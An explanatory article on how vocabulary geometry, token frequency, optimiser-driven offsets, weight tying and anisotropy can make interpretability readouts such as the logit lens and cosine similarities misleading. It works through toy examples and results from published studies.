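# How Much Interpretability Findings Reflect Vocabulary and Unembedding Geometry

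## How a hidden vector becomes words, and what could mislead a reader of it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It does this by computing with long lists of numbers, called vectors, which people can't read directly. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these vectors represent and how the network uses them to produce its output. Many interpretability methods translate vectors into words, usually with the same table the model uses to turn its last vector into a prediction. Researchers apply that table to vectors from earlier in the process.

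Words with related meanings tend to sit close together in the unembedding table, common words sit differently from rare ones, and how the model splits text determines which words have an entry. So if a researcher reports that a model represents "animals" at some layer, the finding may reflect what the network computed, the layout of the table, or both. A vocabulary confound is a competing explanation that attributes a finding to token geometry, token frequency or tokenisation rather than to internal computation.

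### From text to scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 50,257. The model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token in the input. In the largest GPT-2, each embedding has 1,600 coordinates.

From then on the model keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network transforms the vector at its own position. Both parts add their output to what is already there:

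h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The last vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers wrote. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this fact. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

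Two steps turn the last vector into a prediction. The final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and, in some models, adds a learned bias. Then comes the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per token. Each token's score, its logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector (multiply matching coordinates, add up the results):

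logit(token) = (row of W_U for that token) · Norm(h_final)

A token's score, or logit, is high when the vector points the same way as the token's row in the unembedding matrix, and a longer row magnifies the score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

The normalisation can change a reading completely. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) gives figures for one of Google's Gemma-2 models, whose unembedding matrix pairs 256,000 tokens with vectors of 4,608 coordinates. The stored gains run from about −1.1 to 81.5, and the model adds 1 to each before multiplying. It therefore multiplies some coordinates by more than 80 and others by nearly zero, so anyone who skips this step is reading a different vector. The normalisation's bias,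 in models that have one, also matters. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) points out that in GPT-2 the dot product of a token's row with the bias adds a fixed amount to that token's score, whatever the prompt.

The unembedding matrix also has only one row per token, however many meanings the token has. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-2B a sentence about a programmer who reproduces a crash and files a report. The score for "bug" was 20.37 higher than the score for "insect". But the same row is used for both the software fault and the animal, so a reader can't tell from a high score for "bug" alone which of them the vector is about.

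### Features, circuits and the logit lens

Interpretability findings mostly concern features and circuits. A feature is usually a direction in the space of a model's activations (its internal vectors) that corresponds to some concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues' survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses a stricter definition than everyday usage, requiring that the feature's strength both predict the presence of the concept and affect what the model does with it. Many reported features come with evidence only that they predict the concept. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a task. The survey's example is a pair of attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) that together let the model pick up a pattern from its prompt.

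The simplest tool for putting words to an activation is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). (A commenter on the post later found a paper from a few months earlier that had essentially the same technique for BERT, a Google model.) It applies the last two steps of the model to a vector from the middle:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = W_U · Norm(h_ℓ)

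The model computes its real logits from h_ℓ plus everything the later layers add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that the logit lens sets those later additions to zero.

In GPT-2, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of the right part of speech or register, and the later ones came closer to the final answer. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" in some layers before it became "oregressive". Nostalgebraist offered two reasons why the lens should work. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons don't guarantee that it will work, because a network could rotate its vectors at every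 layer and compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, yet give nonsense through the lens.

The post cautioned that the lens shows only part of what is going on. *PatchLens* (2026) notes more specifically that a token that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone a few layers later, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list. Barez and colleagues treat the decoded tokens as, at most, information that someone could recover from the activation, though the model itself may not.

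### Three explanations of one finding

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) sorted the top-ranked token at each layer by how common it is in ordinary text. The ten most frequent tokens dominated in early layers, and rarer words that suited the context replaced them in later layers. The paper interprets this to mean that the model makes a statistical guess while it has little information and then refines it. That may be right, but at least two other explanations would fit the same results.

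One thing that can mislead a reader is a readout artefact, a pattern that comes from the tool rather than the vector. For example, the tool might return "the" and "of" for almost any vector. To check for this, researchers can give the tool vectors that cannot contain the pattern, such as random ones, and see whether it still appears. They can also keep the vector fixed and change the tool, as He et al. did with lenses fitted on text. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, a lens fitted on English and one fitted on Chinese gave different top tokens for every prompt. The activations were identical, so the difference had to come from the lenses.

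Another explanation is inheritance, where the pattern really is in the activations but comes from the token embeddings or reflects general token statistics, and no layer computed it from the context. A researcher can check for this by looking for the same pattern in the embeddings alone, or by keeping the embeddings and scrambling the layers' weights. If the pattern is just as strong afterwards, the layers were not responsible for it.

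The remaining account, and the one most researchers want to establish, is computation in use, meaning that the network derives the pattern from the context and later layers depend on it. Supporting this account requires evidence that the pattern varies with context in ways token statistics cannot explain, and that altering it inside the model changes the output as the account predicts. For the early guesses, the second kind of evidence would be that removing the push towards "the" makes the later refinement go wrong.

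It is easy to confuse an artefact with inheritance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found "significant" brain activity. The paper collects similar failures from interpretability research and reports a new one. A simple classifier was trained on the activations of a BERT with entirely random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews, and it predicted whether a review was positive with better than trivial accuracy. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but the classifier was probably using real information from the input words. Even random embeddings give each word its own vector, so a classifier can detect a word like "awful" in the activations. It would be a mistake to report this information as something the network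 computes. The paper lists this slip, from "decodable" to "computed", among four basic ways an interpretability claim can fail.

A model can use a pattern that it inherits from its embeddings. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, where the embedding goes straight to the unembedding matrix. The whole model is then the product W_U W_E, where W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every larger transformer has the same direct path, because the embedding stays in the residual stream. The embedding of "Barack" therefore directly raises the score of "Obama", and the model uses this contribution every time it predicts "Obama" after "Barack". In larger models the layers also predict some of these word pairs, so one vector can contain both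 an inherited and a computed version of the same regularity.

If a control traces a pattern back to the embeddings, there is less reason to believe that the layers computed it. The network may still use the pattern, and only an intervention can settle whether it does. If the tool returns the pattern for every input, the pattern is a readout artefact, and the reading gives no evidence about the network either way.

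### A tidy list from a meaningless vector

A toy model with four tokens and two coordinates shows how an artefact can arise. The table gives the rows of W_U, and we leave out the normalisation. We then read the vector (0.3, 1), which is arbitrary and represents nothing. The score for "cat" is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 1 = 2.3, and the other scores follow in the same way.

| Token | Row of W_U | Score | Probability after softmax |
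|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 2) | 2.30 | 47% |
| dog | (1.1, 1.9) | 2.23 | 44% |
| Rome | (−1.9, 0.6) | 0.03 | 5% |
| Paris | (−2, 0.5) | −0.10 | 4% |

A reader who saw only the top two tokens, which hold 91% of the probability, would label this vector "animals". With its sign reversed, the label would be "cities". About 98% of all directions in this plane put either both animals or both cities in the top two places. The coherence of the list comes entirely from W_U, where the two rows in each pair nearly coincide, so almost any vector that favours one favours the other.

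The example proves that this can happen but doesn't show how often, because the 98% follows from choosing two tight clusters in two dimensions. In 1,600 dimensions, an arbitrary vector is nearly perpendicular to most rows, and the tokens at the top of its list, which have the highest of some 50,000 scores, may well be unrelated. But real activations are not arbitrary vectors, and how tightly real rows cluster has to be measured.

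Real unembedding matrices contain directions that read like concepts even before the model processes any text. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) computed the directions that account for most of the unembedding matrix in each of three models and listed the top 20 tokens for each direction. One direction in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave INTERNAL, VALID, RESULT and REQUIRED, and another gave software terms such as Arguments and Dependencies. These lists are weaker evidence than they look, because the calculation favors structure that many rows share, which makes some tidy lists almost certain, and because the labels are one author's reading. Even with a method that favors shared structure, most of the 30 leading directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B mixed unrelated languages and subjects.

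An older test on random vectors is a better guide to frequency. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked graduate students to look for a common theme in the 30 top-scoring tokens of vectors from the feed-forward layers' weights, and of random vectors with matching mean and spread. A theme had to cover at least four tokens. In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens fitted a theme for the real vectors and 16% for the random ones. In WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The WikiLM themes from random vectors all concerned names, which make up a large part of that model's vocabulary, rather than meaning or grammar. If only themes of meaning count, the GPT-2 figures are 24.9% and 4%.

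So arbitrary vectors produce some apparent concepts, but in these two small models they produce far fewer than the real weights do. The vocabulary alone cannot explain this difference. The difference also does not show that the models use those concepts, because the students judged lists of tokens and the comparison did not involve changing anything inside either network.

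## What shapes the output embeddings: frequency, training and arbitrary offsets

The rows of an unembedding matrix start as random numbers, and training gives them structure. Some of that structure reflects the text, since tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar rows, and some reflects how often each token occurs. Some also comes from the optimizer and has no effect on the model's predictions.

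### How one training step moves a row

After each prediction in training, an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the token that really came next more probable. The quantity it reduces is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_t, where p_t is the probability the model gave to the correct token t. Write w_i for the row of token i and h for the final vector after normalisation. The logits are w_i · h, so

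L = −w_t · h + log Σ_j exp(w_j · h)

Now differentiate with respect to a single row. The second term contributes p_i h for every token. The first term contributes −h, but only for the correct token's row:

gradient for the correct row = −(1 − p_t) h
gradient for any other row = p_i h

The optimiser steps against the gradient, so the correct token's row moves towards h, and it moves further the lower the probability the model gave that token. Every other row moves away from h in proportion to its token's probability. If the model gave "cat" 50%, "dog" 30% and "Rome" 20%, and "cat" came next, the three rows would move by 0.5h, −0.3h and −0.2h, times the learning rate.

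This rule explains why the rows of related words cluster. "Cat" and "dog" are correct next tokens after similar texts, so training pulls their rows toward similar hidden vectors. *Probability Signature* (2025) gives an example from a small feed-forward network trained on addition, in which the rows for the answer tokens ended up arranged in numerical order. Closeness between rows is therefore evidence about which tokens can replace each other in the training data, but it reveals little about how the middle layers work.

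Rare tokens also cluster. When a token almost never comes next, training rarely pulls its row towards any hidden vector and mostly pushes it slightly away from them. The same hidden vectors push all the other rare rows too, so these rows drift in a common direction whatever the tokens mean. Earlier researchers called this the "common enemy effect" and attributed the lopsided geometry of the whole matrix to it.

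### How the optimiser shifts the whole matrix

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out that this explanation is incomplete. The movements in the example above add up to zero (0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0), and they always do, because the probabilities add up to one. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so it can move individual rows a long way but never moves their average.

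Most language models use a different optimiser, Adam, which keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients and divides the weight's updates by the square root of that average. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured these averages during training and found them roughly proportional to how often each token occurs (a straight line explained about 85% of the variation). If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, its row therefore moves about 100 times further for the same gradient. Adam thus magnifies the small pushes on rare tokens' rows much more than the attraction on common tokens' rows. The movements no longer cancel, and the average row drifts away from zero.

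Coupled Adam fixes this by replacing the separate running averages for each token with one average over the vocabulary. All rows then share a step size, so their movements cancel again. The table compares two models with 2.6 billion parameters, each trained on 210 billion tokens.

| | Standard Adam | Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | 2.131 | 2.129 |
| Average accuracy on benchmark tasks | 49.0% | 49.2% |
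| Length of the average row, relative to the typical row's length | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Correlation between cosines of embeddings and human ratings of word similarity | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Correlation between row length and token probability | −0.52 | 0.69 |

The two models predict about equally well, but their rows differ greatly. The difference was even larger in models of 125 to 760 million parameters, where Coupled Adam raised the correlation with human ratings from at most 0.16 to at least 0.55. With a quarter of the data, however, the larger models trained with Coupled Adam predicted slightly worse than the standard ones. Some drift also remained, and it grew with model size and data. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect this drift comes from using one matrix for both input and output, but they did not test it.

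### An offset with no effect on predictions

Those were separately trained models, so they could differ in many ways. A short calculation makes the point exactly. Add the same vector c to every row of the matrix. The logit of token i becomes

(w_i + c) · h = w_i · h + c · h

The extra term c · h is the same for every token, so it multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(c · h). This factor cancels when the softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials. Every probability therefore stays the same for every text.

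Take the toy model from the previous section and add (10, 0) to all four rows. For the vector (0.3, 1), each score goes up by exactly 3, from 2.30 to 5.30 for "cat" and from −0.10 to 2.90 for "Paris", and the four probabilities are still 47%, 44%, 5% and 4%. Now compare the rows by their cosine, which is the dot product divided by both lengths (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite):

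- before: "cat" (1, 2) and "Paris" (−2, 0.5) have a cosine of −1 / (2.24 × 2.06) ≈ −0.22
- after: "cat" (11, 2) and "Paris" (8, 0.5) have a cosine of 89 / (11.18 × 8.02) ≈ 0.99

The second model behaves identically to the first, although someone judging by the cosines would conclude that it hardly distinguishes a pet from a city.

By themselves, the cosine between two raw rows, their dot product and their lengths therefore carry no information about behaviour, but differences between rows do carry some. "Cat" minus "Paris" is (3, 1.5) before and after the shift, and its dot product with h is the log of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities.

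Centring, which means subtracting the average row from every row, removes the ambiguity, because two matrices that differ only by an offset become identical. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) notes that the average logit is the dot product of the average row with h. Centring therefore brings the average logit to zero, without changing the probabilities. The paper proposes centring as a way to keep training stable. Computers store large numbers coarsely, so large logits can lose precision. If one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128, rounding the first down to 128 cuts its token's probability from 14.2% to 9.1%. In the paper's models of 16 to 221 million parameters, centring after every step prevented the runaway logits that otherwise appeared at high learning rates.

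The offset does matter in some cases. Some developers train with a penalty called z-loss, which grows with the square of the log of the softmax's denominator. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) shows that centring changes this penalty even though it preserves the cross-entropy, so the offset can affect how such a model learns. Gemma 2 squashes its logits into a fixed range before the softmax, so a shared shift no longer cancels. If the model uses the same matrix for its input, a researcher has to centre a copy, because shifting the original would change what the first layer receives.

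Cosines between centred rows still depend on which average is subtracted. The plain average counts an obscure token as heavily as "the". An average weighted by frequency would remove the offset just as well but give different cosines. The cosines also depend on whether the gains of the final normalisation are folded into the matrix. Multiplying each column by its gain and setting the gains to 1 changes the cosines without changing any prediction. Any reported similarity between rows should therefore state these choices. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, for instance, centres GPT-2's rows before scaling them to equal length, because this order preserves the information they hold about token probability.

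### One matrix for input and output

Many models save memory with weight tying, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The saving matters most in small models. In the research model Pythia-70M, which keeps the two matrices separate, they account for 73% of all parameters, compared with 9% in Pythia-2.8B. GPT-2 and Gemma tie their matrices, and Llama 3 does not. Qwen3 ties them in models with up to 4 billion parameters and keeps them separate in models with 8 billion or more.

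An input embedding has to give the first layer useful input, while an output row has to separate the right token from other tokens. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) tests which role shapes a shared matrix more by comparing a tied version of OLMo-1B with an untied one. Because separate training runs produce different coordinates, the paper fits a linear map from one matrix to the other before averaging the cosine between matching tokens. The tied matrix had an average cosine of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix. For a second pair, GPT-Neo and Pythia, the figures were 0.637 and 0.507.

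A tied matrix may resemble an untied output matrix more than an untied input matrix because its gradients, which come from both ends of the network, are larger from the output end. Over the first 1,000 steps of a new OLMo-1B run, about 70% of the total gradient size came from that end. Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input gradients by five in another run. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are small and come from single runs. The imbalance probably contributes to the resemblance, but this experiment can't establish that it explains most of it. The tied and untied OLMo models were also trained on different versions of their dataset.

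Weight tying affects the result of reading a token's embedding through the unembedding matrix before any layer has run. In a tied model, the token's embedding and its output row are the same vector, so this reading tends to favour that token and its neighbours. In the untied OLMo-1B, the input and output vectors of the same token had an average cosine similarity of only 0.012 without a fitted map, so reading one through the other compares vectors in nearly unrelated coordinates.

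### Row length and frequency

Published results appear to conflict on whether common tokens have long or short vectors. *Traveling Words* (2023) found that the longest vectors belonged to odd tokens such as "SPONSORED" and "soDeliveryDate", and the shortest to "for", "an", "on" and "in". Similarly, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that the coordinates of a rare token's embedding vary more, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between this variance and the token's count. With Coupled Adam, however, more probable tokens had longer vectors.

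Much of the conflict disappears once we account for which matrix each result describes and when in training it was measured. Lopardo and colleagues plotted embedding length against token frequency for OLMo-1B after 10,000 steps. Nearly all the untied input embeddings had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0, close to their initial lengths, regardless of token frequency. In the untied output matrix and the tied matrix, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then fell for the most common tokens. The similarity between the tied and output matrices is consistent with *Traveling Words*, which examined a tied matrix and attributes its differences in length to its output role.

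A curve that rises and then falls can produce a positive or negative correlation, depending on which tokens count most. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk correlated length with raw probability, which gives the most weight to a few extremely common tokens, and those tokens are on the falling part of the OLMo curve. The correlation in their standard models also became more negative during training. In the 125-million-parameter model, it went from −0.54 after 5 billion training tokens to −0.66 after 20 billion.

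The optimiser also matters. The correlation between token frequency and row length became positive when Coupled Adam removed most of the shared offset, and plain gradient descent also gave positive correlations, of 0.71 to 0.76. Most likely, much of the extra length of rare rows comes from this offset, which has no effect on predictions. Centring the rows of a standard model and measuring the correlation again would test this directly.

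Other results often cited in this debate concern different quantities. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) reviews studies of the vectors BERT produces after its layers have added context, and these vectors are not rows of any matrix. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, measured how far each token's embedding strays from its average position during training. Frequent tokens strayed less in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models (a correlation of about −0.5 with log frequency), but this is a measure of stability, not length. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) measured distance from a reference embedding instead of from zero. In RoBERTa and Llama 2, the square of that distance was roughly linear in how far a word's associated probability distribution departed from the reference's.

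Frequency shows up much more clearly in the direction of a row than in its length. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, started from the formula for the logits and averaged over many texts:

average log-probability of token i ≈ w_i · (average h) + a constant

If we treat the softmax's denominator as unaffected by any one row, the tokens that are probable on average are approximately those whose rows point along the average hidden vector. In four GPT-type models, a linear function of the rows explained 86% to 89% of the variation in the log of the tokens' average probability, while a control with random vectors explained almost none. Cho and colleagues also edited single rows along the fitted direction to raise or lower a token's probability by chosen factors of up to 20. The result was typically within about 20% of the target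 factor in the smallest GPT-2, but off by nearly a factor of two in GPT-2 XL. So any hidden vector with a large component along this direction will give common tokens high scores, whatever else it contains.

### Which directions of the matrix carry what

Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks the matrix into pieces. Each piece i has a direction v_i in the space of hidden vectors, a pattern a_i with one number per token, and a singular value σ_i. Moving h by one unit along v_i changes the logits by σ_i a_i, so the matrix strongly amplifies directions with large singular values.

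An offset also distorts the singular values and directions. In the toy model, the two singular values are about 3.3 and 2.6. After we add (10, 0) to every row, they are about 19.5 and 1.0, and the new leading direction points mostly along the offset. Miyashita's lists of tokens come from uncentred matrices, so an offset could affect them. The first singular value was 5.9 times the second in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3.8 times in Gemma-2-2B and 1.9 times in GPT-OSS-120B. Miyashita interprets such gaps as different strategies for selecting vocabulary, but a shared offset could produce some or all of them. The leading direction in GPT-OSS-120B favoured the comma, "and", "the" and "to". In Gemma-2-2B it favoured spellings from before the nineteenth century, so the leading direction does not always favour common tokens.

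In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly each singular direction of the unembedding matrix affects frequent tokens. They estimated token frequencies from a public corpus and found a hidden vector whose logits best match those frequencies. Then they deleted the vector's component along one singular direction at a time and recorded how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. In a Qwen, a Llama and a Mistral model, the changes were largest for directions with the largest and smallest singular values. They didn't centre the matrix, so the offset may explain part of the effect at the largest singular values. It can't easily explain all of it, because the logits of rare and randomly chosen tokens changed much less at both ends of the spectrum.

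Finding frequent tokens at the bottom of the spectrum is surprising, because the matrix amplifies those directions least and researchers have often treated them as nearly irrelevant to the output. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) tested that assumption in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, after centring the matrix and multiplying in the gains. Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, replaced the final vector's component along them with its average over many documents, and compared this with a change of the same length within random directions. The change along the smallest directions moved the logits less, yet on average it altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. It replaced the top token in 25% to 48% of documents, against 10% to 29% for the random changes.

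This is because the total movement of the logits counts every token equally, and nearly all tokens are implausible in any given context. After "She poured the milk into the", the prediction depends mainly on the gap between "cup" and "glass", and a tiny change to that gap can change which one the model predicts. Xu measured how much of the difference between the rows of the two leading candidates lay within the bottom 5% of directions. The share was several times the 5% expected for a random direction, while for two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary it was below 5%.

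Frequency accounts for most of this. Pairs drawn in proportion to their average probability had 7 to 11 times the share of pairs drawn at random. The actual leading candidates exceeded these frequency-matched pairs by 29% to 59%, and only that difference is specific to the context. In the median document, the change along the smallest directions hurt the prediction of the real next token about as much as a random change did. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess harm.

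The directions with the largest singular values still matter in total. In nine of the ten models, removing the top 5% hurt predictions at least as much as removing the bottom 5%, because it moved the logits much further. But singular values do not work as a ranking of importance. When Xu deleted the 20% of directions with the smallest values, the loss rose by 0.11 to 1.24 more than when random directions were deleted. Ranking components by how far they move the logits could similarly lead interpretability researchers to dismiss a component that determines which of two likely words the model favors. Xu did not test such methods and measured only the final hidden vector.

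## Anisotropy and claims based on similarity

Many claims about how a model organises concepts depend on the cosine between two vectors. Offsets and token frequency can change the cosines between rows of the unembedding matrix, and cosines between hidden vectors have a similar problem. In *How Contextual Are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), Ethayarajh found that GPT-2's last-layer vectors for two randomly chosen words in running text had an average cosine close to 1. A cosine of 0.95 between "cat" and "dog" in that layer would therefore be no evidence that the model groups animals together.

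This is anisotropy, where unrelated vectors look similar because they share a few dominant directions. Vectors that spread evenly in all directions are isotropic.

### Two measures that can disagree

The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine between randomly chosen pairs of vectors. It is about 0 if the vectors spread evenly and 1 if they all point the same way. If we average over every pair, including each vector with itself, it takes a simple form:

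average cosine = (length of the average unit vector)²

Here a unit vector is one of the original vectors divided by its length. The average cosine therefore measures only how strongly the vectors share a common direction.

An older measure uses the partition function. For a direction c of length 1, this is

Z(c) = Σ_w exp(c · v_w)

with one term for each token w. If the vectors v_w are the rows of the unembedding matrix, Z(c) is the softmax's denominator when the final vector is c. The isotropy score is the smallest value of Z across all directions divided by the largest, so a score of 1 means that Z is the same in every direction. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) gives both definitions and uses the average cosine, because nobody can feasibly compute the exact ratio.

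The two measures can support opposite conclusions about isotropy. Suppose half the vectors equal u, which has length 1, and the other half equal −u. The average cosine is 0, although all the vectors lie on a single line. Z is 1.54 times as large along u as it is perpendicular to u, so the isotropy score is 0.65. Now suppose all the vectors are identical and have length 0.01. The average cosine is 1, but every exponential is close to 1 for any c, so the isotropy score is 0.98.

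Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Hacking*, expand the exponential, which makes the difference clear:

Z(c) ≈ |V| + Σ_w c · v_w + ½ Σ_w (c · v_w)²

|V| is the number of tokens. The middle term depends on the average vector and disappears after centring. The last term then determines the score, and it depends on how much more the vectors vary in some directions than in others. The average cosine contains little information about this. Zang and colleagues go on to replace the score with the ratio between the largest and smallest variance in any direction. That ratio is easier to compute, but it can be far larger than the original measure, because it leaves out the constant |V|.

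Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, compared the input embeddings of six recent models. They show how much the choice of measure matters in practice.

| Model | Average cosine | Length of the average row |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

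Shravan concludes from the last column that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times more anisotropic than Llama-3.2-1B. However, the average row also gets longer if all the rows get longer. If the rows within each model have similar lengths, the two columns together imply a typical length of about 100 in GPT-OSS-120B and about 1 in Llama-3.2-1B, which more than accounts for the gap. By average cosine, the rows of GPT-OSS-120B are less aligned than those of Llama-3.2-1B, and SmolLM2-135M, the smallest of the six models, stands out.

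### When a few coordinates dominate

A single coordinate can account for much of the direction that hidden vectors share. Suppose two vectors have 768 coordinates, as in the smaller BERT, and 767 of them are +1 or −1 at random. The cosine over those 767 coordinates is near 0. If the last coordinate is 50 in both vectors, it adds 2,500 to the dot product, and each squared length is 2,500 + 767 = 3,267, so the cosine of the full vectors is about 0.77. A researcher relying on cosine would judge the vectors similar even though 767 of their 768 coordinates are random.

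*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found this pattern in real models and called such coordinates rogue dimensions. Often just one to three of them dominated the cosine. They were not the coordinates that mattered most to the model's behaviour, so a high cosine could reflect something the model hardly used. The paper recommends standardising each coordinate, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example above, the last coordinate is the same in every vector, so it would drop out.

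### The dispute over the cause

If the vocabulary causes anisotropy, then similarity between hidden vectors may be another effect of token frequency. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (2019), Gao and colleagues argued that the vocabulary does cause it. On their account, the softmax keeps pushing the rows of rare tokens in one direction, as the previous section described, and the vectors end up in a narrow cone. Biś and colleagues (2021) later found that subtracting the average vector made the representations almost perfectly isotropic, which is consistent with the vectors having drifted in a shared direction.

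*Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* supports this account by changing the training target. Syntactic smoothing moves part of the training reward from the correct next token to tokens that occur as the same parts of speech, so a rare verb gets some of the reward when a common verb is correct. The researchers measured frequency bias with pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. They compared the model's accuracy when the grammatical sentence had the more common words with its accuracy when it had the rarer ones. The gap was as large as 13.7 percentage points in standard models. Smoothing reduced both this gap and the average cosine in an eight-layer model trained on about 10 million tokens. This is good evidence that the training target affects anisotropy, but it doesn't isolate the push on rare rows, because the new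 target changes the training of every layer.

In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) looked for anisotropy in models where the rare-token account would not predict it. Character-level and byte-level models have no long list of rare words, yet they had even higher average cosines than models that predict words or word fragments. Every layer of every speech model they tested had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Most convolutional image models, which have no attention, were close to isotropic.

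The same paper proposes a cause of anisotropy within attention. An attention head gives each position a query and a key, and the dot product between a query and a key determines how much one position draws on another. Godey and colleagues added the same random vector to every input of an untrained BERT layer. Larger vectors made attention concentrate more on a few positions. They also tracked a real BERT during training and found that the average query and the average key drifted along a common line, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones. Either kind of drift makes the dot products larger in magnitude. Training could therefore produce such drift if the network benefits from focused attention.

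These experiments show that the vocabulary can't be the only cause of anisotropy, but they don't show that attention needs anisotropy. The untrained layer shows that drift sharpens attention. The paper proposes the reverse, that a need for sharp attention causes drift, and its evidence is that the two developed together in BERT. Byte models don't fully rule out the frequency explanation either, because bytes also differ greatly in frequency. "Inherent" is also too strong, since one of the paper's own image transformers, MiT, was isotropic. Machina and Mercer (2024) replied in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the larger Pythia models are isotropic too. They traced this to the final normalisation, which was tuned in these models in a way that favours isotropy. Pythia uses ordinary self-attention, so attention alone can't be sufficient to cause anisotropy.

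Bernas and colleagues studied anisotropy during training. They argue that weight updates mostly reinforce the directions in which activations already vary, so early dominant directions become more dominant. In ten models, they identified the main directions of variation in early activations and measured how much of the gradient lay along them. Early in training, these directions often had at least ten times as much gradient energy per dimension as other directions. This ratio usually fell later in training. In the last layer of EuroBERT-210m, for example, it fell from 18.6 to 1.66.

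This fits a self-reinforcing process, but almost any network would pass the energy test. The gradient of a layer's weights is a sum of error signals, each multiplied by the layer's input. If the inputs vary mostly along a few directions, the gradient will tend to lie along them too, whether or not this makes the final vectors more anisotropic.

The accounts are compatible and partly concern different objects. The rare-token account is strongest for the rows of the embedding and unembedding matrices, while the attention account concerns vectors inside the network. So a high average cosine in a middle layer does not by itself show that the vocabulary caused it. But when the average is high, a raw cosine should be compared with a baseline from unrelated words in the same layer. Ethayarajh subtracted such a baseline from his similarity measures for this reason.

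### A case in full: do hierarchies form right angles?

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reports that concepts such as "animal" and "mammal" have a simple geometric arrangement in the unembedding matrix. This well-known claim uses a more elaborate correction than a baseline.

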